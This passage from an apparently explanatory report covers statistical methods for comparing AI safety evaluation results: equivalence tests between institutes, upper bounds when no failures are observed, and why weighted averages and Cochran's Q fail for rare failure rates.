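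Equivalence tests are most informative when two evaluators test the same model, because the model's true level then cancels out of the difference. If chance errors in the corrected arithmetic scores are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the difference between the US and Singapore institutes is about −1.0 to 1.4 points, so their results are equivalent within a margin of 2 points. The interval for the US and UK institutes is 0.3 to 2.9 points, which extends beyond that margin and doesn't support equivalence. Cochran's Q was not significant for the three institutes together, so that test alone would not have shown that the two pairs differ in this way.

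If each developer tests only its own model, a successful equivalence test shows only that the reported rates are close. Their methods could still have shifted the rates in opposite directions. Such shifts can be large. In an example from Singh, one model's accuracy on an arithmetic benchmark rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when the software that extracts answers changed, although the model's responses stayed the same.

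### Failure rates near zero

Testers need to choose the margin with particular care when failures are rare. A large enough test could show that models with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.9% are equivalent within a margin of 1 percentage point, even though the second fails nine times as often. A ratio margin, such as the one for generic drugs, avoids this problem but requires large tests. To show that two models with true failure rates of 2.5% have a ratio between 80% and 125%, testers would need about 13,400 prompts per model. With true rates of 0.1%, they would need about 340,000.

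A developer may also observe no failures at all. The simple standard error is then zero, as if the test had been perfectly precise. A better method finds the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce no failures. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. A developer needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

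The bound covers only failures that the judge detects. If the judge catches 80% of harmful responses, the bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.38%. The prompts must also be independent. If the 1,000 prompts are 100 requests in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of a request give the same result, the test contains only 100 separate observations and the bound is 3%.

Comparisons between two rare rates are even weaker. If two models are each tested on 1,000 prompts and one has no failures, the other must have at least six for an exact two-sided test to find a difference at the 5% level. Even then, the difference could come from the testing methods rather than the models.

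Suppose one developer reports no failures on 500 prompts and another reports none on 5,000. The upper bounds on their failure rates are 0.6% and 0.06%. The second developer has better evidence of safety, but the results give no reason to think its model is safer than the first. Deeks and colleagues warn against that inference in medicine, because researchers choose the sample sizes and those choices carry no information about the risk.

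Cochran's Q and the usual weighted averages also become unreliable when failure rates are near zero, because each source's weight depends on its own result. Suppose three evaluators give one model 1,000 prompts each and find 1, 3 and 5 failures. Together they found 9 failures in 3,000 prompts, or 0.30%. But the source with one failure has the smallest standard error, so it gets about five times the weight of the source with five, which lowers the weighted average to 0.20%.

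A source with no failures would get infinite weight, so software often adds half a failure to avoid dividing by zero. Deeks and colleagues say this usually biases comparisons towards no difference, and they advise against weights of this kind for rare events. They report that Peto's method performed best in simulations for rates below 1%. This method compares the number of events in one group with the number expected if both groups had the same risk, and it works when the groups are similar in size and the effect isn't very large. Evaluators could use it if they each tested the same two models, but it can't compare developers that each test only their own.
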